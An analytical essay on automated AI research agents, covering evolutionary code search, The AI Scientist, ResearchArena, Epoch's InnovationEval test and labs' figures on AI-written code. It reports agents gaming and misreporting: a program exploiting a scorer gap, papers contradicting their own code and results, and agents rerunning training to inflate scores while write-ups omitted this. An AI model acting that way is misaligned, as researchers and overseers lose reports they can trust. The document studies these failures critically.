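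Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which also weakens their comparison. The ranking of methods can depend on how many runs each one gets, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 separate runs of 200 iterations for each method and task. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX had the worst expected result from one run and the best from 40. On another task, AdaEvolve made no further progress after 40 iterations, so most of each run was wasted.

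The same experiment uncovered a fault in a scorer. The task was to schedule 100 database transactions quickly, but the scorer never checked that the schedule included all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one and skipped the other 99, and its score was more than four times any earlier result. This happened in two of 40 runs, so a single run would have missed it 95% of the time. The scorers for learning rules could have similar gaps. Li and colleagues report a single AlphaEvolve run and acknowledge that another might have found different components.

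Smith's results look even worse for elaborate loops. He built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, test it and explain any difference, and it wrote a good program for finding patterns in DNA. He then compared ten versions of the loop with repeated one-shot requests to the same model. Seven did no better than the one-shot requests, and the full version did worse while using seven to eight times as many tokens. A bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt did best. Smith still defends systems like AlphaEvolve because they rely on many samples and an outside scorer instead of the model's own account of its reasoning. His experiment only partly supports this defense, since it shows that sampling with selection works well but not that keeping a population of programs improves the results.

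These critics did not test losses or learning rules. The closest evidence comes from *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes evolving an algorithm for training a model to predict molecular properties. In 100 iterations of ordinary evolution, the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was a direct child of the original. When the system searched the web and wrote a research proposal before each rewrite, the score reached 0.815. As in Karpathy's second round, looking things up seems to have helped more than further attempts without new information.

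The best score among POISE's variants of GRPO rose from 49.9 in the first generation to 52.5 in the fourth. Later variants may have built on lessons from earlier ones, or POISE may just have made more attempts by then. Comparing these variants with 63 that the language model proposed independently, each starting from GRPO, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The objections concern the search more than the algorithms it finds. Gideoni and colleagues themselves point out that a discovery can be valuable even if the method that found it was nothing special. Anyone can run VAD-CFR on a new game and compute its exploitability exactly, so it matters little to users whether AlphaEvolve found it by luck. But the evolved version of GRPO was chosen using the same tests that produced its reported score, so measuring how much better it is than GRPO requires new training runs and new questions.

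## What methods do paper-writing and open-ended research agents propose?

Some agents choose their own research question, test a method and write a paper about it, whereas an evolutionary search rewrites whatever code people give it. These agents freely propose new training objectives and other methods, but these rarely improve results by much. When a score rises, the cause is often something other than the method the paper describes.

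### The AI Scientist, with and without a template

The best-known agent of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with several universities. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that starts from a template, a small working program that a person wrote, such as one that trains a network on the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes changes to the template, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any it finds in the literature. A coding assistant then edits the template, runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes the paper. The whole process costs less than $15 per paper.

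Four of the resulting papers are about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts getting new examples right long after it has memorized its training examples.

| Subject of the paper | Layer |
|---|---|
| Ways of choosing the starting weights | Run settings |
| A different learning rate for each layer of the network | Run settings |
| Extra training examples made from existing ones | Training data |
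| How short a description of the trained network could be | None (a measurement) |

None of the four proposes a new loss, probably in large part because the template already supplies a network, a loss and a training loop. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version mostly proposed incremental changes to existing code.

The second version has no template. It starts with a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, then writes its own code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of experiments: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or vary parts of a method to see what each one contributes. Because the harness reserves a stage for tuning, a tally of this agent's experiments would include plenty of tuning regardless of the idea.

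The paper describes one such run, which tried to slow down learning in certain weights so that the network would rely less on shortcuts, such as the color of a handwritten digit. The run included this change to the update rule from the first step. The later steps were mostly data work, tuning and repairs, such as adding and rebalancing datasets, adjusting the strength of the slowdown, and fixing crashes. They also brought in a pretrained network.

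### A new loss term that did not help

The template-free version also wrote a paper that passed peer review. In 2025 its developers submitted three papers to a workshop on ideas that had disappointed in practice, held at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, and the developers then withdrew it as planned.

That paper, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), adds a term to the loss of a network that reads a sum such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and predicts the result:

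```
L = average (predicted − true result)²
    + λ × 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²
```

Here h(t) is the network's internal state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and λ is the weight of the new term. The penalty discourages large jumps in the internal state. The agent predicted that this would help the network handle new combinations of familiar numbers and operators, but accuracy was about 84% without the penalty and stayed the same or fell with larger values of λ.

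The paper describes a penalty on the network's internal state, but Yamada and colleagues found that the code applied it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol at the input. This version had little chance of working because it pulls the embeddings of "3", "7" and "+" toward each other, and the penalty is lowest when all of them are identical and the network can't tell the symbols apart. The network can also reduce the penalty without learning anything. If every embedding shrinks to a tenth of its size, the penalty falls to a hundredth, and the next layer can compensate with weights ten times as large. The paper nevertheless presents the falling penalty as a sign that the network had become more compositional.

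The test was also weak. Yamada and colleagues found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. If this means that 57% of the 200 test expressions also appeared in training, only the other 86 or so tested the paper's claim.

The paper also misreports a change that raised the score. In one experiment the agent added attention to the network. According to the text, accuracy stayed about the same, but the paper's graph shows 100% with attention, well above the version without it. Yamada and colleagues ran additional tests, in which this network's accuracy fell considerably on harder sums. Still, changing the architecture helped on the agent's own test, though the paper is right that changing the objective didn't.

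Proposing a new objective is much easier than finding one that works better than the existing one. The new term takes a line or two of code, and The AI Scientist could write a paper about it whether or not it worked. An agent told to raise accuracy would probably have dropped the term after the first comparison, so a benchmark that looks only at final code, as AI4AI-Bench does, would not have counted it. Some of the contrast between paper-writing agents and the agents in earlier sections may therefore come from which attempts are counted.

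The developers picked three ideas from about 40, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each set to the workshop, which welcomed negative results. The accepted paper shows that an agent can propose a new objective and run an experiment on it, but gives little evidence of how often agents do so.

### 117 papers and their code

The AI Scientist follows fixed stages. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave ordinary coding agents short guidelines and left the rest to them. In this setup, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer science topics, from computer vision to operating systems. Zhang and colleagues then compared every paper with its code and logs.

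| Share of papers (%) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a method | 46 | 13 | 79 |
| Report an empirical study | 46 | 87 | 10 |
| Propose a benchmark | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Contradict their own code or results | 31 | 5 | 77 |
| Have too few or too small experiments | 26 | 41 | 82 |
| Leave out planned experiments or parts | 18 | 21 | 33 |

The agents had the same topics and guidelines, but the share of each agent's papers that propose a method ranged from 13% to 79%, so some agents evidently tend to build things and others to measure them. Zhang and colleagues don't sort the methods by layer. Such a count would mostly reflect the assigned topics, since an agent told to write about compilers will propose changes to compilers.

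A paper contradicts its code if it reports numbers that aren't in the logs, gives settings that differ from the configuration, or describes parts of a method that the code lacks. In the last case, nobody has tested the method as described. Kimi Code proposed the most methods and had the most contradictions, and the agent that proposed the fewest methods had the fewest. This could be because a new method gives an agent more to misdescribe, or because Kimi Code spent the least time per paper (4.1 hours, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code). Data from only three agents can't separate these explanations. Comparing how often each agent's method papers and empirical studies contradict their code would help.

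These problems are hard to detect from the text alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected and accepted human papers at ICLR (5.34 and 5.59). Different reviewers, who could also inspect the code and logs, scored the same papers 0.85 lower, though the change of reviewers may explain part of the drop.

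Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. When Codex repeated the eight topics that need a GPU, this time using eight H100s instead of one weaker card, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

### Settings and algorithms among executed ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored research ideas without having the model write a paper. They had a language model propose ideas in plain words and turn each one into code, which they then ran. The two projects were to improve GRPO training of a small mathematics model and to improve a script from the modded-nanogpt contest. Each search had ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, some prompts asked for variants of ideas that had beaten the original code, and the others asked for completely new ideas.

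A language model then sorted all the ideas into changes to settings and changes to the algorithm. The original code reached an accuracy of 48.0% on the mathematics project and a loss of 3.255 (lower is better) on the language-model project.

| Project | Model | Settings: share | Average | Best | Algorithm: share | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (accuracy, %) | GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0 | 50.2 | 95.0% | 44.5 | 60.0 |
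| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 48.4 | 69.4 | 58.9% | 45.0 | 67.4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 44.4 | 50.4 | 96.3% | 46.5 | 61.6 |
| nanoGPT (loss) | GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 84.6% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 68.7% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 91.3% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

These shares are almost the reverse of those in AI4AI-Bench, where most submissions changed only how training was run. Part of the difference comes from how Si and colleagues define an algorithmic idea, which is any idea that needs new code the original didn't support. Replacing one normalization layer with another therefore counts as a new algorithm, although it changes neither the loss nor the update rule. The prompts probably matter too, since many of them asked for something completely new, whereas the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch only had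 to lower a score.

Algorithmic ideas were riskier than changes of settings. On the language-model project, GPT-5's average settings idea did about as well as the original script, while its average algorithmic idea did far worse. The best result came from an algorithmic idea in four of the six searches and from a settings idea in one, and the two kinds tied in the other. Si and colleagues count this in favor of algorithmic ideas, but the models also proposed many more of them. On the GRPO project, Opus 4.5 proposed about 480 algorithmic ideas and 18 changes of settings, and the best of 480 attempts will usually beat the best of 18 even if the two kinds are equally good. On the language-model project, the best of its 70 or so settings ideas came within 0.006 of the best of its 730 algorithmic ones.

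The highest score on the GRPO project, 69.4%, shows how unreliable the labels can be. It appears in the table as a settings idea. But Si and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4.5 had found that a simpler training objective worked better than GRPO's, and had then tuned the settings around it. With A for an answer's advantage and "ratio" for its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the two objectives are roughly

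```
GRPO:     min( ratio × A,  clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )
simpler:  log p(answer) × A
```

Clipping keeps the ratio close to 1, which limits how far training can move the model based on old answers. Removing clipping changes the loss. Either the original code already offered the simpler loss as an option, or the labeling model misclassified a later variant of the idea as plain tuning.

It is also unclear how much the simpler loss contributed. On the first update after the model writes a batch of answers, the ratio is 1 and both objectives change the weights in the same way, so they differ only if the code makes several updates per batch. Much of the 21-point gain may therefore come from the tuned settings.

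The same doubt applies more clearly to another of Sonnet 4.5's ideas, which was to adjust the mix of easy and hard problems during training and combine this with "the proven hyper-parameters" from earlier rounds. It scored 64.0%, up from the original 48.0%. But tuned settings had reached 69.4% without any such adjustment, so the adjustment may have contributed nothing, or even done harm.

On the language-model project, Opus 4.5's winning recipe combined several architecture changes, tuned settings and a running average of checkpoint weights. It cut the time to reach the contest's target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry in December 2025 took 2.1 minutes.

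Si and colleagues also tried to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. They used GRPO, with each idea's score after execution as the reward and zero for ideas that didn't run. On the language-model project, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best ideas did not improve. The number of ideas that proposed either swapping the normalization layer or averaging checkpoints rose from 51 of 128 at the start of training to 119 of 128 by the end.

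The reward is 1 divided by the loss, so an idea that runs and matches the original script gets a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran got that reward, increasing the share of ideas that run from 63% to 80% would be enough to produce the entire rise. The training probably taught the model mostly to avoid ideas that crash, and simple edits seldom crash.

### How SDPO works

InnovationEval, a harder test from the research institute Epoch AI, checks whether an agent can find a learning rule as good as one that people recently found. The test is built around SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a training method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

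GRPO gives each answer a single reward, so a long program with one mistake gets the same signal on every token. SDPO gives each token its own signal, using feedback such as an error message. First, the model answers the question. Then the same model reads the question together with the feedback, and works out how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions toward these better-informed ones. In simplified form, the signals for one token are

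```
GRPO:  reward of the answer − average reward of its group
SDPO:  log( p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens)
            / p(token | question, earlier tokens) )
```

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)` and receives feedback not to include n. Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 afterward. The signal is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, so training makes the plus sign less likely there. Tokens whose probability the feedback doesn't change get a signal of zero.

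SDPO changes the supervision signal and the training objective, but not the network or the questions. It can learn from a group in which every answer fails, unlike GRPO, because the error messages show what went wrong. When the only feedback from a task is whether an answer is right or wrong, SDPO uses a correct answer from the same group as feedback for the others.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO. On programming problems with error messages, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the improved GRPO. On science questions and tool use without such messages, SDPO reached 70.2%, compared with 66.6%. SDPO takes little extra time because the model only rereads its answers, which is much faster than writing new ones.

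### Three thousand GPU-hours to match it

Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results of InnovationEval in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and decide when to stop.

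On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts that fit the task, the figure fell to 15%. SDPO's published lead on programming problems is 7.6 points, so 15% of that would be about 1.1 points. Sol's improvement seems to have come from earlier methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

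Both agents tried to make up the difference through luck, by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. Their records show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

Later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not need to discover the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it did not match the published result either.

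These failures suggest that having the idea is only part of the difficulty. SDPO has details that are easy to get wrong. Hübotter and colleagues found that training became much more stable when the model that reads the feedback changed more slowly than the model in training, and when they used a different measure of the distance between the two models' predictions. An agent that left out either detail could have concluded that the method didn't work. ResearchGym's agents had the same trouble when they knew a withheld method's core idea but still couldn't beat the baselines.

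The comparison is demanding, though, because Epoch AI chose SDPO for having worked, while most human attempts to improve on GRPO presumably fail or bring small gains. It would be fairer to compare the agents with several human teams given the same 3,000 GPU-hours. The test also covers only one discovery so far, and Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the research context of 152 highly rated ICLR papers and compared 456 attempts with what the human researchers had done. The agents often failed to reach the key decisions. A different decision can also be good, so this comparison does not show whether an agent's method would have worked.

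### What the write-ups credit for the score

In InnovationEval, the agents' reports were a poor guide to the cause of their results:

| Model | What the write-up presented | What produced the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new mechanism, with no mention of reruns | Earlier methods and repeated runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new mechanism that improved results, with reruns mentioned in passing | Repeated runs; no real improvement |
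| GPT-6 Astra | A method with no mention of SDPO | Mostly a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One substantive change as the main novelty | Mostly other parts of the method |

The reports described real mechanisms at length but left out that these had little effect. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. Anyone who classified the agents' work from these descriptions would have recorded four new learning methods. Reading only the code would have led to a similar mistake, because the mechanisms were there. In ResearchArena, by contrast, the described parts were sometimes missing from the code, so reading the code would have been enough to discover the discrepancy.

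To learn what a new mechanism contributes, a researcher has to remove it, leave everything else as it is, and train again:

```
contribution = average score with the mechanism
             − average score without it, after the same tuning and number of runs
```

Reporting the average run instead of the best one removes most of the advantage of rerunning an experiment, and tuning both methods equally prevents a gain from a better learning rate from being credited to a new loss function. The workshop paper on sums made a comparison of this kind by testing its penalty at different strengths, so it could report that the penalty didn't help. The AI Scientist's harness required such tests, and the workshop welcomed negative results. The agents in InnovationEval, by contrast, had to beat a baseline, so an honest comparison could only lower the result they had to report.

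## What do agents change in the daily work of AI companies?

In InnovationEval, agents had one goal, to find a better learning method. AI companies give their agents whatever tasks come up, and they mostly describe software engineering: writing and fixing code, running evaluations and keeping training jobs going. A few reports describe agents changing how a model learns, but the companies mostly publish totals, which don't show how often this happens.

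### Code, repairs and experiments

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark report that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing, Claude's share of code contributions passed 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The rise from 8 to 45 times in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may measure different things.

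In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold in the company's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested environment settings one by one and, in two hours, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. This would usually have taken two to three days. The API fixes were unrelated to training, and the second repair let training continue as before.

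An earlier Anthropic staff survey fits these examples. Engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and understand existing code, and 27% of the work it helped with would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa (2026) quotes in an analysis of the company's figures, describes the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

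OpenAI describes a similar division of labor in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* lists the agents' main activities as coding, evaluations, troubleshooting infrastructure and monitoring runs, with high-level planning a small part. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

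The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also rose, reaching a record in August. Part of the increase may have come from computing power, which grew substantially over the same period. The count doesn't show what the experiments tested.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

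The 26% comes from a scale of automation levels. Park (2026), in a Korean-language summary for the PyTorch Korea forum, gives the August results for the upper levels:

| Level | Claude's role | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| AL4 | Leads | 26% |
| AL3 | Collaborates | More than 64% |

(Anthropic reports that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and the last figure is calculated from that by subtraction.) So "led" describes a level below full autonomy, and Claude was a collaborator in most of the work.

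The scale may exaggerate how suddenly things changed. When most work is rated one level below "leads," a modest improvement in the agents can raise much of it to "leads" within a few months. Anthropic also used its own language model to rate how much Anthropic's model had done. According to Park, outsiders would need two things to verify the index, a common method across companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

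Leading a piece of work is also different from choosing which work to do. Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed the models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent that made every decision could therefore do more harm than good, depending on how often researchers go wrong.

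### Faster code for training and serving

The most precise reports concern systems code, probably because a speedup is easy to measure. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its evolutionary code search, had sped up a matrix multiplication operation used to train Gemini. Large networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which chips split into tiles. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the tile sizes. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

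The two figures are consistent if the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. With p for that fraction,

```
time saved = p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × p
0.187 × p  = 0.01,   so   p = 0.053
```

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, by about 32%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of its own successors without any new learning rule.

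A second example is balancing the load when running a trained mixture-of-experts model. The model's experts are spread over many GPUs, and if the most heavily used experts sit on the same GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. A balancing algorithm decides which experts to copy and where to put them. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve to rewrite such an algorithm, and the new version ran five times as fast as the best one they compared it with. Users would not get answers five times sooner, because computing the arrangement is a small part of serving a model. The Berkeley algorithm only rearranges experts that are already trained, whereas the load-balancing loss that Lange and colleagues evolved is used during training.

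Anthropic's best-known research figure also concerns speed. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that people shouldn't expect real training runs to speed up as much. The test is good evidence that agents have become very capable at systems work but, like RE-Bench's GPU task, it can't show whether they would choose to change the loss function.

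### Reported changes to how models learn

One of Anthropic's examples does involve the learning rule. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In this setup the weak model's judgments are the supervision signal for the strong model. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the result by how much of a gap it closed:

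```
share of gap closed = (strong model, trained by weak − weak model alone)
                    / (strong model, trained on right answers − weak model alone)
```

Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model could reach with correct answers, and agents closed 97%. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. The humans had about a week, perhaps 80 working hours between them, while the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed experiments on how a model should learn, but there is no sign that the result has reached a product.

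A recommendation system at Google provides better evidence that agents' changes get used. In early 2026, Google engineers described a setup in which agents built on Gemini proposed changes to the optimizer, architecture and reward function of a YouTube recommendation model. One agent tested many ideas offline on proxy metrics, and another tested the promising ones on live traffic. Several changes went into production.

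The reward function matters most for what viewers see, because a new one can change which videos the system favors, whereas a faster kernel would recommend the same videos at lower cost. But outsiders can't repeat the live tests without YouTube's traffic.

The examples differ both in what the agents changed and in whether the change was put to use:

| Work | Layer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API fixes | Product code, outside training | Live service |
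| Anthropic's crashing jobs | Systems code | Internal training runs |
| AlphaEvolve's tile sizes | Systems code | Gemini training |
| Berkeley's expert placement | Systems code | Research result |
| Anthropic's weak supervisor | Supervision signal | Research result |
| YouTube's recommendation model | Optimizer, architecture, reward | Live service |

The table can't show how common each kind of change is, since companies choose which successes to describe.

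### Why a share of code does not show the layer

An overall share of code is an average over every layer, weighted by the number of lines:

```
AI share of all code = Σ (layer's share of all code × AI share within that layer)
```

Suppose that loss functions, supervision and update rules make up 0.1% of the code a company merges. If Claude wrote none of that code one month and all of it the next, its overall share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. So a company could report that Claude wrote 90% of its code whether people or agents wrote every new loss function. Measuring the share of work that Claude leads has the same problem. If 2% of the work concerned the learning rule, Claude could lead all or none of it and still lead 26% of the work overall.

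Amounts of code are also hard to convert into progress. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to do this with a standard economic model in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and writing. (He stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree.) If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, the model gives

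```
increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.8
```

The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa points out that this stability is a coincidence and occurs only when the amount of code grows by a factor of about 7.4. With the filing's newer figure of 45 times as much code, the same equations and assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12, which makes researchers' real gain harder to estimate.

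The model also assumes that new code is as good as old code. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Dividing by that factor brings Kwa's estimate down to around 2. He also describes people at METR using agents for things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly argues that even if AI writes 90% of the code, the engineers' gain could be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

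Kwa still thinks a gain of about 2.5-fold is reasonable. But research also needs computing power, and under the formula he borrows to account for this, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research and development as a whole only 1.8-fold. None of these estimates distinguishes between work such as designing a new training objective and work such as improving a dashboard.

### Who checks the figures

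Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own agents, and both have an interest in the results. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June account while preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industrywide pause in AI development. High figures support both efforts. OpenAI had publicly set a September 2026 deadline for its research intern, and Fortune reported that the company met it by its own metrics. A company can also have a reason to report low figures. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold in its risk assessments, and a company that wants to avoid stricter safeguards would prefer to stay below it.

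Anthropic's survey figures have drawn the most criticism. In March 2026 the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People also judge their own speed poorly. In an earlier METR study, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

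Even people who accept a survey's answers disagree about what they imply. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

METR has since had much better access. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company did not yet believe that its research was twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic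 Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Some of the speedup since the previous year could come from having more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which by his formula would speed up progress about 1.6 times with no help from agents. In a separate review of the risk report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

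METR's assessment was the best chance so far for outsiders to see what the agents work on, but the public learned little about that work because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers, and a better loss function would be such information. Companies have good reason to publish line counts but keep a new learning rule secret, so the shortage of public examples is weak evidence that agents rarely find such improvements.

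### What a company could publish instead

A useful disclosure would count the changes to a released model's training recipe since the previous model. For each layer, the company would report how many changes an agent proposed, how many an agent only wrote at a person's request, and how many a person made without an agent. It would also need to count the ideas that agents tried and dropped.

For the larger changes, the company could also train a smaller model with and without each change and publish the difference, as Google in effect did when it reported both the faster operation and the 1% cut in training time. It wouldn't need to describe the change itself. For example, it could say that agents proposed three of the five new loss terms and that these accounted for a tenth of the improvement, which would give competitors very little to copy.

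OpenAI's follow-up from November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks agent use, researchers' time, lines of code changed, experiments and an index of model capability. OpenAI could also break down the figures for code and experiments by layer (data, settings, architecture, learning rule and systems code). Anthropic already uses a classifier to sort some of its work by subject. In one week of July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that went to AI-led work. Park notes that outsiders could check these shares by running the classifier again on a random sample. The same classifier could sort work by layer, and the outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could check the labels against the code.

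## Do agents build trained networks or hand-written programs?

Sorting changes by layer doesn't show whether the agent's final product is a trained network or a hand-written program. An agent can write a thousand lines of code to produce only a file of weights, or run thousands of experiments to produce seven lines of Python. Most of the agents described so far produced trained networks, largely because their tasks required them.

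### Four kinds of product

| Product | Example | What makes the choices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Models that agents submit on PostTrainBench | Weights |
| Network trained under a new loss | Models trained with the evolved version of GRPO | Weights |
| Explicit decision rule | Google's scheduling function | Readable code |
| Harness | The Darwin Gödel Machine | An existing model, steered by readable code |

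If a network is trained with a new loss, someone who receives only the final weights can't tell which loss was used. A harness's code shows when it calls the language model and what it does with the reply, but not how the model arrives at that reply.

A network and a program can be hard to tell apart. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent system for problems whose answers a program can check. One problem was to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers. An agent designed one with five parameters. In the next session, agents cut the count to one by moving four weights into the Python code as constants. This didn't change the arithmetic, so Ganesan went back to counting such constants as weights.

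Sometimes the final product is a mathematical method rather than a trained network or a program. AlphaEvolve, for example, rewrote a gradient-based program that searches for ways to multiply small matrices. It changed the optimizer and added a loss term that pulls the program's numbers toward integers and half-integers. The rewritten program found a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can check this method exactly and use it without the optimizer or the loss term.

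### Google's scheduling rule

Google's data centers use a scheduler called Borg to assign each incoming job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are free, and those processors then sit idle because no further job fits. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how the search rewrote the function that ranks machines for a job. The new function is short:

```
c = processors the job needs / processors free on the machine
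m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the job would use the same share of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. The function therefore prefers machines whose free resources have the same proportions as the job. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
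|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine B scores worst although it has plenty of room, because the job would leave it with 18 free processors and only 8 GB of memory. C beats A because c + m is smaller on emptier machines. Many packing methods instead fill the fullest machine first.

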